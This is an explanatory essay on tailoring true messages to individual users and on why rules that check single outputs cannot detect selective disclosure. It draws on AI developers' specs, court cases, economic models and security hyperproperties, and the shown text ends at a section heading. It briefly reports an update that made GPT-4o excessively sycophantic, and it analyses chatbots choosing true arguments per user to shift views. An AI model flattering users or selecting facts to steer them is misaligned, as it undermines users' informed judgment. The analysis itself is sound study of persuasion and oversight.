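# Fitting true messages to each user: what rules on single outputs miss

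## Rules on single messages and the choice of who sees what

Advertisers, political campaigns, health services and AI systems often tailor their messages, which means choosing or writing them to suit a person's profile. A profile is whatever the sender knows or infers about the person, whether from a stored purchase history or from a remark the person made two sentences ago. Tailoring by several personal attributes at once, usually in a political or commercial campaign, is called microtargeting. Tailoring doesn't require saying anything false. For example, a sender with a dozen true things to say and room for two can send each person the two that will influence that person most.

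Most rules on persuasion apply to the message itself. A claim must be true, a political answer must give both sides, and an advertisement must name its sponsor. A newer question is whether rules must also cover the choice of who receives which true message. People who agree on nearly everything else about honesty disagree about this.

### From health leaflets to chatbots

Public-health researchers did much of the early work on tailoring. A printed leaflet on smoking or breast screening gives every reader the same reasons, including many that do not apply to them. From the early 1990s, researchers used computer programs to assemble letters from a stock of paragraphs, using questionnaire answers to match each person's risks, habits and reasons for delay. Two women overdue for a mammogram could get different letters, one about the cost and the other about fear of the result. Few people objected,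 since the sender wanted roughly what readers wanted for themselves, and readers had supplied the information themselves.

Political campaigns have also used data to choose who sees each message. From the 1960s, American direct-mail fundraisers sorted voters by mailing list. In the 2004 presidential race, Republican strategists combined voter files with consumer data to score individual voters. Facebook and other platforms later let campaigns run many versions of an advertisement at once, each visible only to the users they had chosen. The practice became notorious in 2018, when journalists reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, though it is doubtful how much the firm achieved with its profiles. In 2019, Twitter stopped taking political advertisements and Google reduced the attributes campaigns could use to target theirs.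 European law has since restricted political targeting further.

With a chatbot, the sender no longer needs a stock of prewritten paragraphs, because a language model writes each message on the spot. The sender also does not need to buy data about users, because they describe themselves as they talk.

### Rules that need only the message

A per-output rule is a rule that an inspector can check by looking at one message at a time. Examples are "every factual claim must be true" and "every answer on a contested policy must include an argument for each side". The inspector needs the message and the facts, but she does not need to know who read the message, what that person believed beforehand or what they did next.

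Rules on single messages have a large practical advantage because a sender can comply with them without knowing anything about the recipients. A reviewer can take a thousand messages from a log, without names, and mark each one. Two reviewers who disagree can at least point to the same text, and software can stop a bad message before it goes out. Any rule about a message's effect on a mind needs a model of that mind, and the sender is usually best placed to build one. A regulator who wanted to check effects would have to gather the same personal data that made people nervous in the first place.

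AI developers also rely on judging one message at a time. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave and illustrates many of its principles with sample replies that follow or violate them. In 2025 OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank individual replies by how well they fit the Spec, then compared those rankings with how members of the public judged the same replies. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content and other limits on speech.

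Rules on single outputs also suit newspapers and broadcasts. An editorial reaches people who agree with it and people who disagree in the same words, so if the wording is fair, there is little left to regulate. When the sender can choose which message each person sees, there is more to regulate than the wording.

### A congestion charge, two readers, nine messages

The message pool is the set of messages that pass the per-output rule and that the sender may send. A selection policy maps a user's profile and question, possibly at random, to a message in the pool. It is written π(m | p, q), the probability of sending message m to a user with profile p who asks question q. A per-output rule determines which messages may be sent but does not restrict which profiles each message is paired with.

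Suppose a city plans a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre, and residents ask a chatbot about it. A rule requires every message to include one true argument for the charge and one true argument against it. There are three arguments for it (cleaner air, money for buses, safer streets around schools) and three against (the cost to drivers, lost trade for shops, cameras that record number plates). Ana has asthma and drives to work. Ben has children at a school on the main road and dislikes surveillance. Each argument would change Ana's and Ben's support for the charge by the following number of points on a scale from 0 to 100.

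| Argument | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Air | +6 | +1 |
| Buses | +2 | +2 |
| Schools | +1 | +6 |
| Cost | −5 | −1 |
| Shops | −2 | −2 |
| Cameras | −1 | −5 |

This example assumes that the effects of two arguments add. With three arguments on each side, there are nine ways to pair one from each side in a message, and all nine messages are true and balanced in the sense of the rule.

An operator who favours the charge sends Ana "air and cameras" and Ben "schools and cost", which moves each of them by 6 − 1 = +5. An operator who opposes the charge swaps the two messages, which moves each of them by 1 − 5 = −4. An operator who sends both of them "buses and shops" moves neither, since 2 − 2 = 0.

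The operator who favours the charge and the operator who opposes it have sent the same two messages, once each, so their logs differ only in who received which message. Both operators must therefore get the same result under any per-output rule, however strict, even though Ana's support differs by nine points depending on the operator, and so does Ben's.

A tighter rule on messages does not help much. Suppose the regulator also requires the two arguments to be about equally strong for the average resident, and that Ana and Ben represent the city. Air and schools are then worth an average of 3.5 points each, and cost and cameras −3 each. "Air and cameras" and "schools and cost" each net half a point, so a reasonable regulator would pass both. The messages are lopsided only for a particular person. To require balance for the actual reader, the regulator would need Ana's column of the table,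 and the per-output rule would no longer be convenient to apply.

Much of the operator's power comes from matching messages to people. If Ana and Ben must get the same message, an operator who supports the charge can get an average of at most +1.5 (with "air and shops" or "schools and shops"), and one who opposes it can get no lower than −1. If the operator can choose a message for each person, the range is −4 to +5. The pool as a whole is close to neutral. A message drawn at random moves each reader by a third of a point on average, and reading all six arguments moves each reader by one point.

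The example uses numbers chosen to produce a gain. Real senders have to guess the values in the table, arguments overlap, and people forget what they read. The gain also depends on Ana and Ben weighing the arguments differently. If everyone weighed them alike, the same message would be best for all. But the gain does not depend on any trick in the messages, which is what matters for rule-making.

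### What the operator has not done

The operator has not lied. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and each argument here is true.

The operator also has not misled Ana by omission in the ordinary sense, where a true sentence leaves a false belief that another sentence would have corrected. For example, "The charge will cut fumes by a fifth" is misleading if the figure holds for only one street, and an inspector who knows the subject can catch that from the message alone. Ana has no false belief about air or cameras. At most she has a false belief about the selection, such as that these are the two leading arguments or that Ben got them too. The boundary is not sharp, though. If Ana had asked for the main arguments, a reply that left out the cost to drivers would come close to misleading her within a single message.

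Countdown clocks, flattery and invented scarcity exploit biases to get around a person's judgment. Fitting a true message to a user can instead give them a good reason, such as cleaner air for someone with asthma.

The operator has used selective disclosure, which means revealing only some true facts and choosing them for their effect on the receiver. Every short message leaves things out, so omission alone cannot be the fault. A friend who knows Ana well would mention air, because she has asthma, and cost, because she drives. That message moves her by 6 − 5 = +1. A friend of Ben's would mention schools and cameras, which also moves him by +1. Hearing all six arguments would move each of them by the same amount. The friends tailor as heavily as the operator does, using the same profiles and the same pool of arguments, but in this example they distort nothing. The problem is what the operator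 uses the profile for, and an inspector reading one message cannot tell the operator's choice from a friend's.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and rebuilt it around five values, which the company set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the two that bear on influence: honesty and transparency, which requires a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts, and human agency, which requires it to leave people better able to understand things, make their own choices and act on them. An inspector can apply the honesty standard to one reply at a time, but it is harder to judge from a single reply whether the model has met the agency standard.

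The passage closest to Ana's case comes from the earlier, October 2025 edition, in which OpenAI (2025) included among its "red lines" the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation and for undermining human autonomy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared that edition with the new one, reported the red lines unchanged, and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice. The words "targeted" and "scaled" cover more than a single reply, since nobody can tell from one message whether someone picked it for its reader or sent a million others. But both words describe manipulation, and the dispute is over whether sending Ana a true argument about air is manipulation.

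The worked examples in the 2025 edition show what kinds of persuasion OpenAI allowed and prohibited at the time. In one, a parent of young daughters with a special interest in AI leans towards Candidate X and asks the model to change their view. In the approved reply, the model declines to tailor political persuasion to the user, then offers neutral information on AI policy, more information that a parent of daughters might care about, and general arguments for Candidate Y. OpenAI counts a reply that argues outright that X would be terrible for AI policy as a violation, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they want to manipulate. In two further examples, the model refuses to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities and posts that stir up British 18–25-year-olds through their economic anxieties.

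In all three cases the user names the target in the conversation, so a reviewer can apply the rule to one exchange. Ana's case contains no such request. The approved reply to the parent still selects information according to the user's interests, which is sensible and helpful but formally a selection policy. Respondents to OpenAI's 2025 survey gave substantial support to more tailored political content, but the company declined to allow it.

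OpenAI promises that personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override any principle above "guideline", the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority. It encourages outside developers who build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, so a campaign that built its own chatbot would not be bound by the promise, though it would still have to follow OpenAI's usage policies. Even where the promise holds, it applies to each reply separately, and the replies to Ana and Ben could each respect every principle in the Spec.

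The 2026 revision added a section on the use of memory and other context, in which OpenAI looked beyond the single answer. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should not use context "merely because it is available", must keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and must answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalization. This standard compares Ana's answer with the one she would have got with an empty profile, but not with Ben's. The test is whether her answer is better, and Ana may well think an answer about air is better.

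日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October editions of the Model Spec, describes one of the new examples. A user who once asked for help in resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. Placing the order at once is a violation, and so is a flat refusal; the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. The concern here is that the model will misjudge what one person wants, which is a different problem from persuasion that varies from person to person.

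Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character than on rules of action, but it is fairly specific about influence. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

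In Ana's case, the model could easily disclose "I mentioned air because you have asthma", but not "I left out the cost because you drive". The test therefore covers the selection of arguments as well as the text, which a check on truth or balance can't do. However, it depends on the model to detect what it is doing, and it doesn't work when the operator's own software chooses the arguments and the model only writes up the two it receives.

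Anthropic also has Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be the best policy overall. This is reasoning across users, but it produces one response for many possible senders, and a main purpose is to deal with the few who would misuse the answer. A cross-user rule instead involves comparing the answers that users with different profiles see, or would see, when they ask the same question. None of the provisions above calls for that comparison.

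Published rules also do not guarantee how models behave. OpenAI states in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect that document. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their developers' rules, cites the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic.

### Where people disagree

There are three competing views. The first is that per-output rules are enough. Ana got a true argument on each side and can ask for more, and she will discount the message if she is a wary receiver, someone who allows for the fact that the sender picked it for her. (An unwary receiver takes the message for a fair sample.) The second is that rules must constrain the selection policy itself across users. For instance, a rule could require that Ana and Ben get the same arguments in answer to the same question unless something other than their persuadability explains the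 difference. Supporters of the third view would leave the selection policy alone and instead limit the data senders can use to build profiles, or make senders publish every message so that journalists and opponents can compare Ben's with Ana's.

Much of the disagreement is about who is wronged, if anyone is. It may be Ana, or it may be a public that argues about the charge without ever having heard the same case. People also disagree about how much difference tailoring makes. A rule that would be justified if tailoring added five points may not be justified if it added half a point. A third dispute is whether AI systems already choose content by user, with or without being instructed to. Researchers look for this with counterfactual pairs, two inputs that are identical except for a stated attribute of the user.

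The last dispute is over checking whether a system follows a cross-user rule. No single message can break such a rule, so it is what computer scientists call a hyperproperty, a requirement on a set of system runs taken together. An inspector may be unable to tell from any single run whether the requirement is met. She would need many runs or access to the system, as well as a way to permit the differences that people want, such as telling Ana, who drives to work, what the charge will cost her each month.

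## The view that true and fair messages are enough

People who think per-output rules are enough start from the fact that attention is limited, so every speaker has to select. Ana's chatbot had six true arguments about the congestion charge and room for two, so it would have left out four whatever it knew about her. On this view, a rule against selection is unreasonable because every speaker would break it. A rule can reasonably require a message to be true, to include the other side where fairness calls for it, and to avoid tricks. A message that meets those requirements gives the listener a real reason, and she can weigh it, check it, ask what else there is to say, or ignore it.

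### Selection with and without a profile

Concern about selection predates the use of personal data. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1922 that a newspaper is the result of a whole series of selections about what to print, where to put it and how much space to give it, and that "there are no objective standards here." Editors make these choices even when every reader gets the same page.

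Sending everyone the same message does not make it good either. If the city had to send Ana and Ben the same two arguments, it might choose the ones about buses and shops. Ana would then get a balanced message that left out air and cost, the two arguments that matter most to her.

We usually praise people who choose what to say to suit the listener. A teacher who explains compound interest to one pupil with a phone contract and to another with a farm loan is teaching well, and nobody expects her to give both the same example. In Britain, at least, doctors have a legal duty to tailor information to the individual patient.

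Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician knew this but did not mention it. She told Mrs Montgomery that the baby was larger than usual, that she would be able to deliver vaginally, and that the team would perform a caesarean if difficulties arose. The baby's shoulders got stuck, he was deprived of oxygen, and he has cerebral palsy.

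In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure a patient knows of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The doctor has to select information with the patient in mind, because "bombarding the patient with technical information" does not meet the duty.

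The judgment also limits a doctor's reasons for choosing what to tell a patient. The obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she thought most diabetic women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The judges replied that a doctor may argue for the option she prefers, but only after making sure the patient knows the considerations for and against each one. The lower courts had excused the obstetrician partly because Mrs Montgomery never asked about specific risks. The Supreme Court still imposed a duty to disclose the risk, which weakens the reply that Ana can always ask for more.

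Still, the case gives some support to the defenders of per-output rules. By her own account, the obstetrician treated diabetic patients in general the same way she treated Mrs Montgomery, so she would have broken no rule that compared what different diabetic patients heard. The judges faulted her by asking what Mrs Montgomery herself needed to know. That test goes beyond a per-output rule because it depends on who is listening, but it doesn't require comparing her with another patient.

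### Persuasion as protected speech

In the United States the view has constitutional backing. Drug companies send salespeople, known as detailers, to doctors' offices and buy reports on what each doctor prescribes. Vermont's legislators found that these reports helped detailers fit their pitches to each doctor's "styles, preferences, and attitudes". In 2007 they required a doctor's consent before pharmacies could sell that doctor's prescribing records for marketing or drug companies could use them in marketing.

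In *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that if detailing changes what doctors prescribe, it does so because it is persuasive, and wrote, "Fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." Vermont had not argued that its law would prevent false or misleading speech. The case therefore shared the main features of Ana's: truthful statements, a profile and a sender with a stake in the outcome.

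The ruling is narrower than its best-known sentence suggests. Vermont had left the same records open to researchers and insurers, and the majority objected to a state deciding which speakers could use them. It called the doctor's right to withhold consent a "contrived choice", because speakers the state favoured would have kept access either way. A privacy law that allowed disclosure in only a few well-justified circumstances might have fared better. The majority also regarded the audience, doctors, as experienced buyers who could decline to meet a detailer. It is uncertain how the justices would treat a rule that bound every sender alike and protected the general public. Vermont's original law had also required detailers to give information about alternative treatments, which is close to a per-output rule for balance, but the legislature later repealed that part.

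Alex Baiocco makes the political version of the argument in *Benefits of "Microtargeting"*, a briefing for the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that defends political speech against regulation. A campaign with little money can't afford to address people who will never care about its cause. Targeting lets it find the few who do, helps a newcomer compete with a well-known incumbent, and makes advertising in languages other than English worthwhile. Baiocco also argues that advertisements for everybody tend to grab attention and stir emotion, whereas advertisements for people who already care about an issue can discuss policy. He concludes that a ban on targeting would favour the wealthy and the status quo.

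Baiocco's point about small causes is a good one, although he gives no figures and wealthy campaigns can buy more of the same tools. A tenants' group with $500 would waste nearly all of it on a citywide advertisement. But that group is choosing whom to address, and it may have only one message. The congestion-charge operator already has Ana's and Ben's attention and is choosing which argument each of them hears. A rule could restrict the operator without restricting the tenants. Such a rule would be harder to write for a candidate who has ten policies and shows each voter a different one. Baiocco compares this to a town-hall meeting on a single issue, but opponents and reporters can usually attend those meetings.

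### A seller who can show only one thing

The arguments so far rest on principle, but *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2020) makes an economic one. It argues that people can make better choices when senders pick facts to suit each person, even if the senders do so purely for their own benefit.

In their model, a seller makes an offer worth u₁ + u₂ to a buyer. Each component is her value for one feature, such as a ski resort's family activities or its nightlife. She knows her own tastes but not what the resort has. The two values are independent draws from the same distribution, which she knows. She accepts the offer if she expects it to be worth more than her outside option, R. The seller wants her to accept whatever the offer is worth to her. It can't lie, and it has room to reveal only one component.

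A seller that knows nothing about the buyer's tastes can do no better than reveal a component at random. If the revealed component is worth u to her, she adds the average value for the hidden one and values the offer at u + E[u]. A seller that has studied her reveals the component she values more, which is worth d = max(u₁, u₂). A wary buyer realises that the hidden component can't be worth more than d, so she values the offer at d + E[u | u ≤ d]. An unwary buyer assumes the component was picked at random and values the offer at d + E[u].

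This example uses their model with illustrative numbers. Each component is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5, and the outside option is worth 1.2.

Under random disclosure, the buyer accepts when u + 0.5 is at least 1.2, so u must be at least 0.7. This happens 30% of the time. If a refusal counts as zero, her average gain over the outside option is the integral of (u − 0.7) from 0.7 to 1, or 0.045.

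When the seller reveals the better component, worth d, the hidden one averages d/2, so the offer is worth 1.5d on average. The wary buyer accepts when d is at least 0.8. Both draws fall below 0.8 with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so she accepts 36% of the time. Her average gain is the integral of (1.5d − 1.2) × 2d from 0.8 to 1, or 0.056.

The unwary buyer thinks the offer is worth d + 0.5 and accepts whenever d is at least 0.7, which happens 51% of the time. Her true gain is the same integral with 0.7 as the lower limit, which equals 0.045.

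| What the seller reveals | Offer accepted | Average gain at a fixed price | Average gain if the seller charges each buyer her full perceived gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random component | 30% | 0.045 | 0 |
| The better one, to a wary buyer | 36% | 0.056 | 0 |
| The better one, to an unwary buyer | 51% | 0.045 | −0.036 |

The last column shows what happens if the seller can tell how much each buyer expects to gain and adds exactly that to the price. Buyers with accurate expectations gain nothing. The unwary buyer expects to gain 0.081 on average, pays that much extra, receives 0.045 and so loses 0.036.

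A wary buyer does better when the seller shows the better of two features than when it shows one at random, because she learns the most the other could be worth. If the better feature is worth 0.3 to her, the other is worth at most 0.3, and she can safely turn the offer down. From a random feature worth 0.3, she would learn nothing about the other. Seeing the better feature leads to estimates of the offer's value from 0 to 1.5, while seeing a random one leads to estimates from 0.5 to 1.5. Both average 1, but the wider spread helps her because she is free to refuse. Seeing both features would be better still, with an average gain of 0.085, but there is no room for both.

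Hoffmann and colleagues show that wary buyers gain in this way under many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential. They also show that even a wary buyer loses under some distributions with a thick lower tail, where a feature is occasionally disastrous. The buyer then learns little from the better feature about how bad the hidden one is, whereas random disclosure would sometimes expose it. A drug that usually works well but occasionally destroys a patient's liver fits this case better than a ski resort does.

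The unwary buyer's 0.045 matches the figure for random disclosure only because the values are uniform. Selection makes her accept in an extra 21% of cases, where one feature is above 0.7 and a random pick would have shown her the other, which is below 0.7. The two features average 0.85 and 0.35 in these cases, which add up to 1.2, the value of the outside option, so her losses from accepting more bad offers cancel out her gains from accepting good offers she would otherwise have missed. If values cluster symmetrically around the middle, as in a bell curve, the unwary buyer gains from selection when the outside option is worth more than the average offer and loses when it is worth less. If values cluster at the two ends, the reverse is true.

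### How a consent rule can backfire

In the model, asking buyers for permission before profiling them can do harm, because a seller may be better off if it can prove that it has not profiled them.

Suppose the outside option is worth only 0.6. A buyer who expects random disclosure accepts 90% of the time. A seller that secretly studies her and shows the better feature raises that to 99%, so every seller is tempted to do this. But wary buyers expect it, value the offer less, and accept only 84% of the time. The seller would prefer the original 90%, but buyers have no reason to believe a promise not to study them.

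A consent law makes the promise believable, because a seller that hasn't asked for consent has no profile of the buyer. The seller therefore doesn't ask, and disclosure becomes random. The buyer keeps her data private but chooses a little worse, and her average gain over her outside option falls from 0.432 to 0.405.

Enough competition removes this problem. A seller facing strong rivals needs some buyers to be very keen on its offer. Selection produces more of these buyers, so the seller asks for consent and keeps selecting. With the uniform values used here, two identical sellers are enough. Competition also protects unwary buyers when prices are fixed. If identical sellers all show their better feature, an unwary buyer overrates every offer in the same way and still picks the one with the highest d, as a wary buyer would.

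According to the abstract of *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, consent laws help receivers if and only if competition is weak or asymmetric, receivers are unwary and firms can set personalized prices. The results in the body of the paper don't require all three at once. Even wary buyers can lose from selection under personalized prices, because each buyer pays the difference between her favourite offer and the runner-up, and selection widens that difference. In the uniform example, a wary buyer facing two identical sellers keeps 0.80 on average if both select and 0.83 if both disclose at random. An unwary buyer keeps 0.93 when both select, because she underestimates how far apart the two offers are and so pays less. With many sellers, wary buyers gain from selection even under personalized prices.

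This supports the view that per-output rules are enough, but only under some conditions. A ban on tailoring can leave people worse informed, and so can a mild consent rule. But in the model a truthful seller can also do harm, most clearly when it is the only seller, it sets a personal price, and the buyer doesn't suspect it of choosing which true facts to show.

### How wary people are

Much depends on whether people allow for the way senders select which true messages to show. Farina and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game. A sender knew whether a hidden state was high or low and held a set of grades from A to D. Good grades were more likely when the state was high. The sender could show the receiver one grade, or three in some versions, but could not alter them. The receiver then guessed how likely it was that the state was high. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, while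 receivers were paid for accuracy.

Receivers lowered their guesses to allow for selection, but not by enough. When they saw a single A that was the sender's only grade, they guessed 82% on average. When the sender had picked the A from fifty grades, they guessed 64%. In three of the four conditions with selection, they made about two-thirds of the correction that senders' actual behaviour warranted, and in the fourth about four-fifths. This left their guesses 5 to 12 points too high. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of sophisticated and naive receivers would produce this pattern.

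The game also made it easy for receivers to be wary, because they knew how many grades the sender had to choose from. Ana doesn't know how many arguments the chatbot had or whether it picked hers for a reason. Two other experiments suggest further lapses in wariness. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose either one or two attributes, and they expected receivers to be more suspicious about what was missing when they disclosed only one, but receivers were not. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2022) found that people read messages less sceptically when a sceptical reading would threaten their self-image. A sender with a good profile of someone can choose messages that the person would rather not doubt.

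The number of messages a sender can choose from also matters. Hoffmann and colleagues' seller chooses between two facts. In the laboratory game, the correlation between receivers' guesses and the truth was 0.59 when they saw all three of the sender's grades, 0.62 when the sender picked three from ten, and 0.15 when the sender picked three from fifty. The two set-ups are not directly comparable, because the grades were noisy clues to a single fact, while the seller's facts are about features with values of their own. But a language model that can write any number of true messages seems closer to the sender with fifty grades than to the seller with two facts.

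A per-output rule can require each message to disclose more. When there were ten grades to choose from, showing three instead of one raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62, but when there were fifty, it made no reliable difference. Farina and colleagues doubt that a direct ban on selection could be enforced and see more promise in requiring fuller disclosure, if people have the attention for it. For Ana, a rule requiring all six arguments would remove the operator's choice of arguments, but the same rule would not work on a subject with sixty arguments.

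### From purchases to votes

Hoffmann and colleagues extend their result to elections. Two equally placed candidates each show every voter the issue on which she likes that candidate better. A voter's expected benefit is E[U] + y(E[U⁽¹⁾] − E[U]), where E[U] is what she expects from a candidate chosen blindly, E[U⁽¹⁾] is what she expects from the one she prefers, and y is the chance that her vote decides the election. Choosing which issue to show each voter helps her tell the candidates apart and so increases E[U⁽¹⁾] − E[U], so privacy rules that prevent this selection leave her worse off.

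But a voter gets the benefit only if her vote decides the election. The probability of that, y, is about 2.5% with 1,001 voters and about 0.25% with 100,001, so she has less reason than a buyer to work out what a campaign left out.

The model also leaves out most of what people fear about political targeting. If Ben books the wrong ski holiday, he bears the consequences, but if he votes after seeing a lopsided selection of arguments, Ana has to live under the result too. In the model this does her no harm on average, because voters' preferences are independent of one another and there is no common interest that a misinformed majority could damage. Wary voters gain even if only one candidate selects arguments, but the result for unwary voters requires both candidates to do so. Different assumptions can turn the gain into a loss, as in the election model of *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness,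 and democracy*, where microtargeting by interest groups lowers voters' welfare.

### A trusted assistant with no rival in the conversation

A chatbot user lacks the protection that competition gives a shopper. When two resorts both show their best side, a buyer overrates both but can still rank them correctly. Ana hears from one chatbot and compares its account of the charge with her earlier view, which nobody has tried to make more appealing. This is the single-seller case, in which an unwary receiver accepts too readily. She could easily open a second chatbot, but she would have to think of doing so, and the errors would cancel only if the second operator pushed about as hard in the other direction.

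She is also less likely to be wary. People discount what a car salesman tells them because they know he wants to sell the car. An assistant that helped with her tax return last week does not look like a seller. Her trust is well placed if its operator has no stake in the congestion charge, but she can't tell from the message whether it does. She may also tell an assistant that shops for her how much she wants something before it quotes a price. The unwary buyer in the table lost 0.036 this way.

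A defender of per-output rules can propose another one, that each message must state that the assistant chose the arguments for this user and that its operator favours one side. In the uniform example, making an unwary buyer wary cuts acceptance from 51% to 36% and raises her average gain from 0.045 to 0.056. The required statement would probably achieve only part of that, since the receivers in the laboratory game knew all about the selection and still guessed too high.

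## The view that the choice across users must be constrained

Defenders of per-output rules can answer many objections by requiring the message to include more, such as the other side of the case, further facts, or a notice that the sender selected the facts. Supporters of cross-user rules reply that no such addition settles who receives which message. They offer a logical argument that applies to messages on any subject, and an economic argument based on a model of an election that a candidate can win only by telling two groups of voters different true things.

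### The same log, whoever got the messages

The operators for and against the congestion charge sent the same messages to different people, so any rule that judges each output separately must give both the same result. The same holds if an inspector judges the whole log at once, for instance by counting how often each argument appears, as long as the log leaves out the recipients' names. Shuffling the recipients doesn't change such a log, so her verdict stays the same.

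A test of messages can't establish whether a system is tailoring its answers. An operator may use any policy π(m | p, q) to choose a message m for a user with profile p who asks question q. If a share P(p | q) of the people asking q have profile p, then m makes up a share π₀(m | q) = Σₚ P(p | q) π(m | p, q) of the answers to q. A second operator could ignore profiles and draw every answer at random with the probabilities π₀. Over many users, the two operators' logs would contain the same mix of messages, so any test of messages that fails the operator who tailors will also fail the one who doesn't.

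An obvious fix is to record the user's profile beside each message. The inspector can then forbid particular pairings, such as sending a frightening claim about an illness to someone who has it. The duty in the Montgomery case works this way, because the judges asked what one particular patient needed to know.

But a rule that judges these records one at a time still can't require that two people get the same answer. Suppose answers a and b are both acceptable. A system that sends everyone a treats its users alike, and so does a system that sends everyone b. To allow both systems, the rule must permit four records: Ana with a, Ben with a, Ana with b, and Ben with b. It then also allows a system that sends a to Ana and b to Ben, because it permits each of that system's records.

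### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty in security. They call the sequence of states in one run of a program a trace, and they treat a system as the set of all its traces. A trace property P is a set of permitted traces, and a system T satisfies it if every trace in T is also in P, or T ⊆ P. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because an inspector can judge each run on its own.

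Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general account of requirements that don't have this form. They treat a system as a set of traces and define a hyperproperty as a set of permitted systems. A system satisfies the hyperproperty if it belongs to that set. One example is a limit on the mean response time across all runs. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

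The hyperproperty closest to a cross-user rule is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. As Finkbeiner (2025) summarizes it in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a user with low security clearance must see exactly what she would have seen if a user with high clearance had done nothing. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) write it for a program M with a secret input as M(h) = M(h′) for any two secrets h and h′.

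Putting the profile in place of the secret gives the simplest cross-user rule. If f(p, q) is the answer that a user with profile p gets to question q, the rule is

f(p, q) = f(p′, q) for every question q and any two profiles p and p′.

The security rule is meant to stop an observer from learning the secret, but Ana already knows that she has asthma. The cross-user rule is meant to stop her asthma from affecting the answer. The same formula serves both purposes, because an answer can reveal something about a profile only if it depends on the profile.

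Engineers often specify what a system must do in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every request eventually gets a response". Each formula describes one run at a time. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, extended the language so that one formula can compare several runs, because the original could not express noninterference.

### Two runs to break the rule

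The simplest cross-user rule requires a system to give the same answer to everyone who asks the same question. Ana's run alone can't break this rule, because a system that gives everyone her answer could have produced it. But if Ben asks the same question and gets a different answer, the system has broken the rule, whatever it does later.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if k runs are always enough to expose a violation, so this rule is 2-safety. Their example for larger k is a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them, even across separate runs. They prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of it running side by side. An inspector who can run the system can therefore test a cross-user rule by asking the same question under two profiles and judging the pair of answers as if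 it were a single output. Matching answers don't prove that the system complies, because a profile she didn't try might get a different answer.

A less strict rule could limit how much the answer depends on the profile. Yasuoka and Terauchi study measures of how much an output reveals about a secret. If a password has four equally likely values, then by a standard measure a login program that reports only whether one guess is right reveals 0.81 bits, while a program that prints the password reveals all 2 bits. Noninterference is the special case where the limit is zero.

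Another of their measures uses the chance of guessing the secret in one try. If all profiles are equally likely and the system doesn't answer at random, this measure equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different answers. A limit of 1 bit then allows two versions of an answer, and to show a violation an inspector needs three users who each got a different one.

However, the number of bits a chatbot's output reveals about a user is a poor measure of its influence. Greeting each of a thousand users by a different name reveals roughly 10 bits but persuades nobody, whereas switching between two arguments may change many minds even though it reveals at most 1 bit.

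### Partly random answers

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so even two people with the same profile can get different answers. Even a chatbot that had no information about its users would therefore break a rule requiring identical answers.

Requiring only that every user could get the same set of answers would relax the rule too much. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. The system passes because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. But a programmer could implement that description with a program that always outputs the secret. Similarly, a chatbot that could give any user any argument would pass even if it sent Ana the one about air 99 times out of 100.

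The rule therefore has to compare probabilities:

π(m | p, q) = π(m | p′, q) for every message m, every question q and any two profiles p and p′.

Clarkson and Schneider call the security version probabilistic noninterference. Under this rule, two different answers no longer prove a violation. Suppose a system has two messages, *a* and *b*. If it ignores profiles and picks either message with equal probability, Ana gets *a* and Ben gets *b* 25% of the time. If it gives Ana message *a* with probability 90% and Ben message *b* with probability 90%, that outcome occurs 81% of the time. An inspector who sees it once has some evidence of tailoring, but she needs many more runs and a statistical test to be confident.

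An inspector with full access to the system can avoid this problem by using the same random numbers in both runs. Any difference between the answers must then come from the profile.

### One reference answer for everyone

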